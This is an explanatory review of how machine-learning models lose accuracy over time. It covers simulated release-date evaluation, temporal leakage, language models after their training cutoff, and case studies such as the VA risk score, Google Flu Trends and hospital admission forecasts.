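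Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four newer AI systems that forecast a range of possible outcomes, using a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. For record heat over land in 2022, forecast two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34% better than the European physics-based ensemble. For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55 to 62%. However, the larger figure rests on only 28 actual cases, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened. On those 28 cases, one of the AI systems, WeatherNext 2, was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a standard error score. For extreme cold, however, all four AI systems also did better than the physics-based ensemble on the cases that did occur.

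These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else, so a model trained on the whole globe can predict it without going beyond its training data. A stricter test of extrapolation requires removing similar events everywhere from the training data and retraining the model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also recommends this to learn how much forecasts depend on such events.

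Cyclone forecasts from models with complete training data have improved unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with the European ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025 the best system, FGN, predicted positions better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. Its training data included strong storms, so a lack of them can't explain the error. One possible cause is ERA5, which understates the winds of strong cyclones. FGN's storms remained close to ERA5's in strength even after further training on better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a dedicated cyclone database to the training data. It predicts intensity better than specialized regional models such as HAFS, although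 its input is much coarser.

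## Measuring how accuracy falls on data from later times

Efron split patients by ID number and tested models on one later group. This kind of test can show that accuracy fell, but not how quickly, or whether any model could have done better on the later cases. To find out, researchers train models on data up to many different dates and test each model on all later periods.

### Simulated release dates

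Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, describe a procedure for medical data called EMDOT. The researcher picks a past date as the model's simulated release date and trains the model only on records up to that date, holding out a random part of them for testing. The researcher then tests the model on the held-out cases from the last period up to the release date and on all cases from each later period, which gives a score for each period. The researcher then moves the release date forward by a month or a year and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of the model's settings.

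Few medical researchers worked this way at the time. According to Zhou and colleagues, none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health took time into account in their tests. One obstacle was that publishers of medical data often remove dates to protect patients' privacy.

The EMDOT study covered six data sources on cancer, COVID-19, intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays. Evaluation on a random split across all years mostly gave a higher AUROC than any model trained only on data available by the date in question. The losses over time varied widely. For intensive care, liver transplants and X-rays, AUROC hardly changed over roughly a decade. In a US lung cancer registry, it fell abruptly for several models in 2003. The registry had added fields on the extent of the disease in 1988 and removed them in 2003, so models that relied on those fields lost their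 best inputs. This drop affected models trained on only the latest four years of records, while those trained on the full history avoided it, probably because they had also learned to predict from records that predated the fields.

Adding older training data did not always help. In national COVID-19 data on 941,140 hospital patients, models trained on only the latest four months beat models trained on the full history, no matter how long after release they were tested. The ranking of model types depended on the time since release. For colon cancer survival, a neural network and boosted trees had a slightly higher AUROC than logistic regression on a random split (0.869 and 0.868 against 0.863). In the simulated releases, they stayed ahead for about four years and then fell behind.

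### Harder data or an ageing model

By 2022, image and text researchers had a shared benchmark of this kind, Wild-Time, created by Yao, Choi and colleagues. It compares a model's accuracy in its training period with its average accuracy over later periods. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) recounts that performance fell by roughly 20% on a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, and that methods designed for changing data did little to reduce the drop.

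Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, object that the gap mixes the effect of an outdated model with that of later cases, which may be harder for any model, for instance because the classes have become more alike. To separate these effects, they use a table of scores A(t,u), where t is the time of training and u is the time of testing. Each row shows how one model scores as it ages, and each column compares models of different ages on the same test data. The diagonal holds the scores A(u,u) of models tested on held-out data from their own period.

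Suppose a model trained in 2015 is right on 90% of cases from 2015 and 72% of cases from 2020, so A(2015,2015) = 0.90 and A(2015,2020) = 0.72. The loss is 18 points. Now someone trains a new model in the same way on data from 2020, and it gets only 80% of the held-out 2020 cases right, so A(2020,2020) = 0.80. The loss then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{A(t,t)-A(t,u)}_{0.18} = \underbrace{A(t,t)-A(u,u)}_{0.10\ \text{(harder data)}} + \underbrace{A(u,u)-A(t,u)}_{0.08\ \text{(ageing)}}.$$

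Ten points of the drop come from harder data, because even an up-to-date model loses them. The other eight come from the old model's age, and retraining would recover only those. Dividing the old model's accuracy of 0.72 by the up-to-date model's 0.80 gives 0.90, so the old model is 90% as accurate. Dividing by the old model's own starting accuracy would instead give 0.80, which includes both losses.

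Yearbook, one of the Wild-Time datasets, contains portraits of American high-school seniors, and the task is to predict each student's sex. One model that Iovine and colleagues tested scored 99% in its own period, around 1970, and 77% over the following years. That 77% was about 90% of the accuracy that retrained models achieved, so the retrained models must have averaged about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 lost points therefore came from harder data and 9 from the model's ageing. In plots of the images, the male and female portraits form separate clusters for 1955–1964 and increasingly overlap afterwards, which fits this explanation.

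The ratio can also show ageing that ordinary scores miss. On satellite images of land use, two methods had nearly the same accuracy in the period they were trained on, 32.8% and 32.5%. On images from later years, the first was 63% as accurate as retrained models and the second 76%. Iovine and colleagues also measure how many years a model's score stays above a chosen percentage of the retrained model's score. With the threshold at 60%, the first method lasted 2.9 years on average and the second 5.1.

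Their other measure of lifespan, the time until the change in accuracy becomes clearly detectable, is less informative. It was around six years for every method, which they interpret as a common limit. But the data allowed only six years of follow-up, and they recorded seven years for any model that never crossed the detection threshold. For the second method, eight of the ten values were sevens, so the average mostly reflects the length of the follow-up.

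A(u,u) can also reflect the amount of training data as well as difficulty. If the newer model trains on all data up to 2020 and the older one on all data up to 2015, the newer one has a larger training set as well as more recent data. Zhou and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by cutting the full history down to the size of the recent window. Sometimes an old model beats the retrained one, and Iovine and colleagues then record the ratio as 1. The method also works only in retrospect, because it needs enough labelled data from time u to train a new model.

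### Do the most accurate models age fastest?

Holzinger and Colletti filled in such tables for many kinds of neural network in three domains: Yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, star ratings predicted from the text of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the subjects of scientific papers posted to arXiv from 2000 to 2025. For each cutoff, they trained a model on everything up to that date. They defined "decay" as the difference between the average score on the diagonal and the average score on later periods, without dividing by A(u,u).

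Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 models on Yearbook. Twelve were trained only on the portraits, including multilayer perceptrons, which process an image as a flat list of numbers, and convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in the image. The other nine were frozen encoders, large networks trained earlier on other images, to which the researchers added only a simple final layer. The convolutional networks were the most accurate on portraits from the training period and lost the most points on later ones. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that raise accuracy within the training period are the first to become uninformative as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change.

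The table gives four of the models, with an added last column. Guessing is right about half the time on this task, so that column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| Yearbook model | Accuracy in own period | Accuracy later | Points lost | Advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 14 | 68% |
| ConvNeXt (frozen encoder) | 80% | 71% | 9 | 69% |
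| Small multilayer perceptron | 69% | 62% | 7 | 63% |
| DINOv3 (frozen encoder) | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

By this measure, the convolutional network did not degrade faster than the others. DINOv3 started at 66%, only 16 points above chance, and lost half of that margin. The convolutional network also had the highest accuracy of all 21 models on data from later years, which is normally what matters when choosing a model.

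Another weakness of the averages is that early models, which had little training data and were close to guessing, weigh heavily in the later scores. A model trained up to 1905 contributes 103 later scores and a model trained up to 2012 contributes one, whereas each contributes one score to the diagonal. At individual cutoffs, the pattern often differs from the averages. Among models trained up to 1944, frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and convolutional networks lost 17. Among those trained up to 1978, most did better on later years than on 1978 itself, and the convolutional networks gained about 5 points. Because a trained model doesn't change, the later portraits must have been easier than those of the late 1970s.

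Amazon reviews provide better support for the claim. The researchers scored these models by squared error, averaged so that each star rating counted equally. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, closely fitted reviews from the period they were trained on. When they were trained only on the first half of 2014, their error rose by 0.24 on later reviews, twice as much as for simple networks that ignore word order, and ended up higher (1.10 against 0.99). With a training cutoff in 2017, the recurrent networks' error still rose more, but it remained slightly lower than the simple networks' error on later reviews.

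On arXiv papers, the trained models all had an average AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.98 on data from the period they were trained on, and it fell by about 0.03 on data from later periods. Frozen encoders did not reliably have smaller drops on arXiv. DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest drop of any model on Amazon reviews but the second largest on arXiv.

The study shows that accuracy in the training period does not predict how many points a model will lose. Short-lived features are a plausible explanation, which resembles Efron's conjecture about weak predictors. Holzinger and Colletti looked for evidence of it in maps of which pixels influenced the predictions. As the training data grew from 1950 to 1970, the pixels that influenced the convolutional network narrowed to the eyes, while those that influenced the perceptron stayed spread over the whole picture. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that the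 maps do not isolate the cues responsible.

### Temporal leakage

The arXiv experiment also has mild temporal leakage, which means training on information that would not have been available when the prediction was due. Every trained text model used word representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, including the models whose own training data stopped in 2000. As a result, the early models probably keep their accuracy on later data better than models built at the time would have.

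More often, leakage comes from a random split and makes the original score too high. The score then drops when researchers switch to a time split, and the drop looks just like drift. Retraining can recover accuracy lost to drift but not accuracy that came from leakage, which the model never had in use.

Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPEST*, report an especially large drop. The task was to identify which of 45 truck drivers was at the wheel, using steering, braking, heart rate and similar signals. Each driver made one continuous drive of 40 to 60 minutes, which the researchers cut into 60-second windows. On a random split of these windows, an existing model, DriverRep, identified the driver in 99.89% of windows. Its accuracy fell to 33.35% when it trained on the first 80% of each drive and predicted the last 20%.

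The test data were at most about 12 minutes newer than the training data, so the drop in accuracy was hardly due to the model becoming outdated. Under the random split, DriverRep could match nearly every test window to neighbours from the same minutes of the same drive, much as Efron's forest relied on neighbouring days. Leakage may not explain all of DriverRep's 66-point drop, because the last part of a fixed route covers different roads, and the drives included a staged cyberattack on the truck. Still, the random split was useless for choosing a model. TEMPEST, the researchers' own model, scored 99.99% under the random split, practically the same as DriverRep, but still scored 91.21% under the time split.

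A harder test used a second dataset, with four separate drives from each of ten drivers, and held out one whole drive. TEMPEST's accuracy was between 41% and 66%, depending on the drive held out, and DriverRep's was between 17% and 37%. A model's accuracy can therefore be much higher on later data from the same session than on the next session, so even a time split can overstate it.

Leakage can be subtler in forecasts of how information spreads. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, studied "cascades", such as the reposts of a message or the citations of a paper. A model is given the early part of a cascade and predicts how much more the cascade will grow. Researchers in this field usually assign whole cascades to training or testing at random. The two sets share no cascades, but they include cascades from the same weeks, so a model can learn about a burst of activity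 that hadn't happened yet at the time of the forecast.

On physics citation data, Peng and colleagues found that errors were 38% to 151% higher under a time split than under a random one, depending on the model. CasFlow performed best on the random split, but CasTemp, which Peng and colleagues designed, performed best on the time split. On each of their three other datasets, the best model was the same under both splits, but the second-best changed. The increase in error should not be attributed entirely to leakage, because the new protocol also changes the task. Models used to see each cascade from its beginning, but now they see whatever happened in a fixed calendar window, so many cascades are already under way.

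A simple baseline can help distinguish leakage from staleness. In *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction*, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) predicted how long computing jobs would run on a French research network. Their best model on a random split explained 70% of the variation in runtimes. On a time split, a different model did best but explained only 24%. They also tried a baseline that averages the runtimes of the same user's earlier jobs, weighting recent ones more heavily. This baseline never uses jobs submitted after the one it is predicting, yet its score also fell, from 64% to worse than always predicting the mean.

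The likely reason is that a random split leaves the user's latest jobs in the training data, while a time split excludes all jobs from the test period. If so, a system that kept updating its records could regain much of the lost accuracy. The baseline does have some leakage, because it includes every job submitted earlier, even those that were still running and whose durations were unknown. When a user submits 50 similar jobs at once, the baseline could apparently use the runtimes of the first 49 to predict the last.

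Leakage can also distort the table of A(t,u). If near-copies of the test cases are in the 2020 training data, A(2020,2020) comes out too high, and the 2015 model seems to have aged more than it has.

### Language models after their training cutoff

Large language models learn from text collected up to some date, their training cutoff, and people then use them for months or years. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how text itself changes. They took three large collections of web pages and trained a separate small language model on each year. They then tested every model on every year and subtracted the diagonal instead of dividing by it:

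$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t),$$

where L(s,t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The excess error grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was also larger when a model moved forward in time than when it moved back over the same distance. Later text can mention earlier events, while earlier text has no information about later ones, which may explain the asymmetry.

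Scores do not fall over time on every task. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. The models scored lower on later items when predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but higher on later items when answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. All of that news is older than the models, so events after their training cutoff can't explain the rise. The questions may have become easier, or the training data may cover later years more densely.

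Because scores change in this way, an average over many years is a poor guide to the next year's score. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone gave about a third less error than predicting it from the average of all earlier years.

The cutoff's effect is clearest on questions about events. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable events around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, the period when the models' training data ended. Most models also refused to answer much more often for these later events.

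A drop is harder to interpret for puzzles and programming problems, since solving them does not normally require recent news. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine recent models tested did worse on human-written puzzles posted after their cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fell 6 points, from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 fell 24 points, from 56.5% to 32.0%. With only 56 puzzles after the cutoff, the standard error of each difference is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops exceed twice that. Old puzzles may have been in the training data, or new ones may be harder in ways that hurt weaker models more.

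Keeping such tests up to date is also difficult. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software tasks, had reached 97% by September 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro, which used to add new contest problems every quarter, last published a set for July to September 2025, so testing a 2026 model on problems from after its cutoff requires collecting newer contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks.

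### Missing knowledge, lost skill and prior exposure

A language model may do worse on newer items because it lacks facts they require or has lost a skill. Its scores on older items may also be too high because its training data included those items or text about them. Or the newer items may be harder, as in the Yearbook example.

Missing knowledge is the easiest cause to check, because researchers can put the missing facts in the prompt. If the score on new questions recovers, the model still has the skill to use those facts. In one experiment, *NeoQA* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff was December 2023, weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 and compares its answers based on supplied evidence with its answers from memory. *NeoQA* attributes the decline on later quizzes mainly to the model having less useful knowledge, but notes that the questions themselves may have changed.

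Training on newer text helps a little even with events that the new text doesn't cover. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports results for six small models on questions about events that happened after all their training data ended. Further training on recent web pages raised macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1) for five of the six, and by 0.028 on average across all six. The models apparently benefited slightly from knowing the recent background.

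If nobody changes a model's weights, it will do as well on an old test next year as it does today, apart from random variation, so lost skill can't explain a decline in its accuracy. Skills are at risk when developers update the weights, perhaps to add the missing knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a test of this in which researchers trained a model on 20 new facts, one after another. They then stated other invented facts in the prompt and asked questions that required using them. Accuracy was 83.3% before the training and 73.9% after it, even though the prompt contained everything needed to answer. On a separate set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Rerunning an old test after every update can catch such losses.

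Prior exposure is harder to isolate. One approach is to alter the old items so that a memorized answer no longer works. *AlgoBench* (2026) does this with programming problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. On altered versions, its score fell by 38.2 points to about 44% for 2020, and by 23.1 points to about 41% for 2024.

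Between 2020 and 2024, accuracy fell by almost 19 points on the original problems but by only 3 or 4 on the altered versions. The model can't have memorized the 2024 problems, so the 23-point gap between the two versions that year probably means that the alterations make problems harder or less familiar. If the alterations have the same effect in both years, the remaining 15 points of the 2020 gap are an estimate of how much memorization raised accuracy that year. *AlgoBench* attributes the whole gap to memorization, which seems to overstate its effect.

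In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones, and its success rate in Scala fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which have much less code to train on, its success rate was low in both periods and hardly changed. This difference suggests that the later tasks were not just harder, since that should have lowered scores in all four languages, although the low OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

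A test can be contaminated even if performance does not drop after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) used questions about arXiv papers from before and after the models' cutoffs. Performance mostly fell after the cutoff on questions that asked for a missing word from the abstract, but showed no such fall on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the same source material. The models had the same training data in both cases, but rewriting the material had removed the drop that indicated exposure.

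A drop in accuracy on later questions does not prove that a model saw the answers to earlier ones in training. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, relative to human forecasters. A model knows more that is relevant to the months just after its cutoff than to later ones, so its accuracy can fall over time even without memorization. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and dates alone cannot distinguish this effect from memorization. The same data are compatible with memorization inflating the scores by any amount from zero to the maximum the scale allows, and adding more questions does not help.

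Their model of partial leakage shows why small amounts matter. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the true outcome. Under squared error, the loss shrinks by the factor (1 − w)², so the share of the error that disappears is

$$1-(1-w)^2 = w(2-w).$$

For example, a forecast of 40%, made without knowledge of the outcome, has a squared error of 0.36 if the event happened. If faint traces of the outcome in the training data move the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. This inflates measured accuracy most for surprising outcomes, where a forecast made without those traces would have been far off.

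To measure leakage, researchers need something to compare the scores with. Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a jump in the scores at the training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop there. The jump can understate leakage if the training data contains little from the last months before the cutoff. Alternatively, they propose using a control model with an earlier cutoff, which can't have seen any of the answers. The change in the control's score from older to newer questions estimates the effect of everything except leakage, if its legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate as the tested model's. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make leakage look larger than it is.

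Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked answers to some models, and these methods detected the leak and tracked its size. In leading commercial models, the methods detected one sign of leakage concentrated at a cutoff. Five models that scored better on older questions showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs tested, although the methods could have missed small effects.

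## What happened to prediction models followed for years

Tests with simulated release dates estimate how a model's performance would have changed over time. Fewer researchers have followed a model that an institution relied on, and even they often have to reconstruct its scores from stored records. Most long studies are replays, in which researchers apply a model to old data as if it had been in use, although nobody acted on its predictions.

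### A risk score for five million veterans

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), the largest health care system in the United States, uses a logistic regression to estimate each week how likely the veterans in its primary care are to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The result is called the Care Assessment Needs score. The VA trained version 2.5 of the model on records from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. Staff see the score as a percentile rank from 0 to 99, and several VA offices treat veterans ranked 90 or higher as high-risk.

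Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied this version using 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. They applied the original formula to the records of every December from 2016 to 2020, rather than using the scores staff had seen, and checked the outcomes the following March. The first three sets of scores are therefore for dates before the model was deployed. The recalculation also included veterans who were in hospital at the time, whom the live system skips.

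The table gives the yearly figures, some of them calculated from the published counts.

| Scores from December | Veterans with the outcome | Average predicted risk | Share of those veterans flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 3.8% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48% | 14.3% |

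Kolla and colleagues emphasize the last column, where the share of correct flags fell by four percentage points, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms in the final year. AUROC and overall accuracy remained stable, but calibration got worse, especially among the veterans with the highest predicted risks. In the table, average predicted risk matched the observed rate until 2018 but was about a quarter too high by 2020.

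Nearly all of the four-point fall follows from the lower base rate. The VA flags the top tenth of the ranking regardless of how many veterans will fall ill, so when fewer do, a smaller share of the flags is correct. If the model had caught the same share of cases in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4% of its flags would have been correct. The actual figure was 14.3%, so the model was ranking veterans about as well as before.

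Kolla and colleagues also found that nineteen of the model's inputs, including office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and some laboratory values, shifted noticeably, mostly between 2019 and 2020. Diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. To see whether the shifted inputs caused the decline in performance, they retrained the model on the 2016 records without them. Its performance fell just as much, which suggests that these inputs were not the main cause.

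The pandemic explains less of the decline than the study implies. Kolla and colleagues compared 2016 with 2018, finding no significant change, and 2019 with 2020. The largest yearly drop came between 2018 and 2019, which they did not compare. That drop affected the scores from December 2019, whose 90-day window closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached most American hospitals. A few weeks of cancelled admissions can hardly account for a fall in the outcome rate from 3.9% to 3.1%. The VA may have changed how it recorded or delivered care, and the extra care that a high score is meant to prompt could have prevented some admissions.

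The extra false alarms also affected a measure the VA uses to track quality of care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed between the 2018 and 2020 scores, from 2.9% to 2.8%. But among flagged veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither died nor entered hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Managers who followed only the overall share would not have seen this change in the group being measured.

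### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known early failure of a model in public use. In 2008 it began to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, a week or two before official figures came out. Google's engineers had chosen 45 search queries from about 50 million candidates because those queries tracked past flu data well. The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

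After Google revised the model, it began to overestimate flu levels instead of underestimating them. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Official figures that were already three weeks old gave a better idea of current flu levels. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered what people typed. If so, Google had itself caused concept drift, since the same number of searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

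### Hospital beds forecast from emergency triage

A hospital can use a prediction model to make decisions about individual patients or to plan for all of them together, and the model's performance can change differently over time in the two uses. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used eight years of records from one emergency department in Perth, Western Australia. They trained boosted decision trees on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict admission from what the triage nurse recorded when the patient arrived. They then tested the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time.

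Adding up the patients' probabilities of admission gives a forecast of the beds needed that day. For example, 100 patients who each have a 30% chance should need about 30 beds. Williams and colleagues measured the difference between this forecast and actual admissions and averaged it over each quarter.

The model's bed error rose from 0.04 beds a day in the training period to an average of 7.42 over the next six years, at a hospital with roughly 62 admissions a day. Someone monitoring only AUROC would have concluded that the model had improved, because its AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875 over the same period.

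The 0.04 is not a fair baseline, however, because it comes from the data used to build the model. It also can't be the typical daily error. With about 180 arrivals a day, chance alone would put even a perfectly calibrated forecast off by around four beds on an average day. The figure makes sense only if overpredictions on some days cancel out underpredictions on others. It is fairer to compare quarters of the simulation, where the error ranged from 0.47 to 13.1 beds. The worst results came in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. The forecast did become badly biased, but not by the factor of nearly 200 that separates the two headline numbers.

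Williams and colleagues also tested two schedules of retraining, each time using all the data collected so far:

| Model | Average AUROC | Average bed error per day | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 7.42 | 0.047 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 | 0.026 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

The last column is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Retraining twice a year reduced the bed error by a little under half, and the two retraining schedules did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. The paper's abstract reverses the bed errors of the two retrained models.

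The retrained models also show that the original had become outdated, even though its AUROC had risen. Later patients were apparently easier to classify, and performance improved more in models retrained on current data. Part of this extra improvement may come from more training data, since the retrained models' datasets kept growing.

The bed error rose over the six years despite retraining, even as the retrained models' AUROC improved. Williams and colleagues suggest that too small a share of the accumulated records reflected recent changes. They did not test training on recent data alone, which had worked better than training on the full history in the national COVID-19 data that Zhou and colleagues studied.

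The inputs had changed too. The mix of presenting complaints differed strongly from the training period in all but one quarter, and a separate classifier distinguished visits in 2016–17 from later ones with an AUROC of 0.70. The study covers a single hospital and one kind of model, so the size of the bed error is weak evidence of what another hospital should expect.

### Ten-year-old training data in intensive care

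In Hong Kong, older training data did surprisingly little harm to how well models ranked patients. In another replay of past records, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) used data from 107,653 intensive-care admissions to 15 public hospitals. The researchers trained ten models, each on a single year from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018, rather than following one model as it aged.

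The model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.852. The one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, and the best, at 0.881, used data from 2013. Training on data nine years older therefore lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03. Age, level of consciousness and urine output were the most important inputs in a model trained on all the years together, and their relation to survival plausibly changes slowly. Predictions of length of stay also improved with newer data, but the average error fell only from 2.72 days to 2.62, about two and a half hours.

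Zhao and colleagues did not report calibration for this test, so the 2008 model may have ranked patients well while giving the wrong risks. There is reason to suspect this because APACHE IV, an American risk score that Hong Kong's hospitals have used to monitor intensive care since 2007, had the same problem. Its AUROC on the full dataset was 0.875, about as good as the newer single-year models, but earlier research found that it overestimated deaths in Hong Kong throughout 2008 to 2018. APACHE IV came from a different country as well as an earlier period, so its error can't be attributed to the model's age alone.

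### When the outcome becomes rarer

Some measures of performance fall when the base rate falls, whether or not the model has become worse. Jadoon, Miakhil and colleagues (2026) encountered this in a retrospective test on bills sent to one US insurer, reported in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*. They trained a random forest on claims created before 21 July 2023 to predict which lines of a bill the insurer would refuse to pay, then tested it on 139,615 lines from the following twelve months.

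The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged lines that the insurer denies, and the area averages precision over strict and lax thresholds. Random guessing gives an area equal to the share of all lines that are denied, whereas it always gives an AUROC of 0.5. The area fell from 0.881 for the first month to 0.777 for the whole year. Over the same windows, the share of denied lines fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while AUROC fell by only 0.035.

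At a single threshold, the model caught 75.6% of denials over the whole year and wrongly flagged 18.8% of accepted lines, so 66% of its flags were correct. If those two rates had been the same but the share of denials had stayed at its first-month level, 77% would have been correct. The base rate alone can therefore lower this figure without any change in the model, and Jadoon and colleagues warn against reading the fall in their main measure as decay. The smaller fall in AUROC suggests that some of the decline was real. That fall probably understates the loss in the last months, because the yearly figure still includes the good first month.

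A falling base rate can also make a score look better. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a 2016 US health survey to identify adults who had lost six or more teeth, then ran it on surveys up to 2024. AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, and the ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Severe tooth loss had become about a fifth less common, so the model was largely still predicting the 2016 rate.

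The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved slightly from 0.094 to 0.090 despite the overprediction. Squared error is usually lower for a rare outcome than for a common one, because a low predicted probability is close to the outcome most of the time. Lam and colleagues would have missed the overprediction if they had relied on the Brier score, even though it partly measures calibration.

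The relation between some inputs and tooth loss probably changed along with the base rate. Lam and colleagues trained a second model on the 2024 survey and compared what the two models had learned about each input. They found a change for smoking and perhaps for income, but did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons.

### The claim that 91% of models degrade

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that performance degraded over time in 91% of the cases they tested. This is the most widely quoted figure on ageing models. It soon appeared in headlines, including Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* and *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* from Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring models.

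The 91% is out of 128 combinations of a model type and a dataset. The four model types were a penalized linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network. Of the 32 datasets, fifteen recorded flight delays at different US airports, eleven recorded the daily closing prices of different stocks, four recorded patients' waiting times at outpatient clinics, one recorded the temperature in Basel and one recorded the humidity there. Flights and stocks therefore made up more than four-fifths of the combinations.

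None of these models was in service. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each, they picked a random release date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model dT days later. They then divided its mean squared error (MSE) by the error at release:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the error has not changed and 2 if it has doubled. The researchers plotted this ratio against the model's age for each of the 128 combinations, but they didn't specify how far it had to rise, or for how long, before a case counted as degraded. Elsewhere they call a model accurate as long as the ratio stays below 2, but they apply that standard only to two example datasets. The percentage of cases counted as degraded could be very different depending on how strict the cut-off was.

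The individual patterns are more informative than the total. Some models stayed accurate for several years, while others lost accuracy gradually and sometimes regained it. A neural network predicting the weather did well for about a year and then failed abruptly, but a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the spread between good and bad runs widened, so an average would have hidden the problem. Errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and waiting times, where the data showed no obvious seasons. On the weather data, these swings were larger for a network trained on three months of data than for one trained on a full year.

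Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a distinct phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. They deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, and found that models given the same data could age very differently. That difference is a good reason to test several kinds of model over time, but it doesn't show that models age without drift. A fixed model has the same expected error on every batch of data from the same distribution, however old the model is, so a lasting rise in error means that something in the distribution has changed. The researchers checked that the outcome had no sudden jumps, but that check could miss a slow trend or a change in the outcome's relation to the inputs.

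A random forest trained on stock prices predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never forecast a price above the highest in that data. If a share then climbs steadily for three years, the forest's error will grow. Even a model whose percentage error stays constant will have four times the squared error once the price has doubled.

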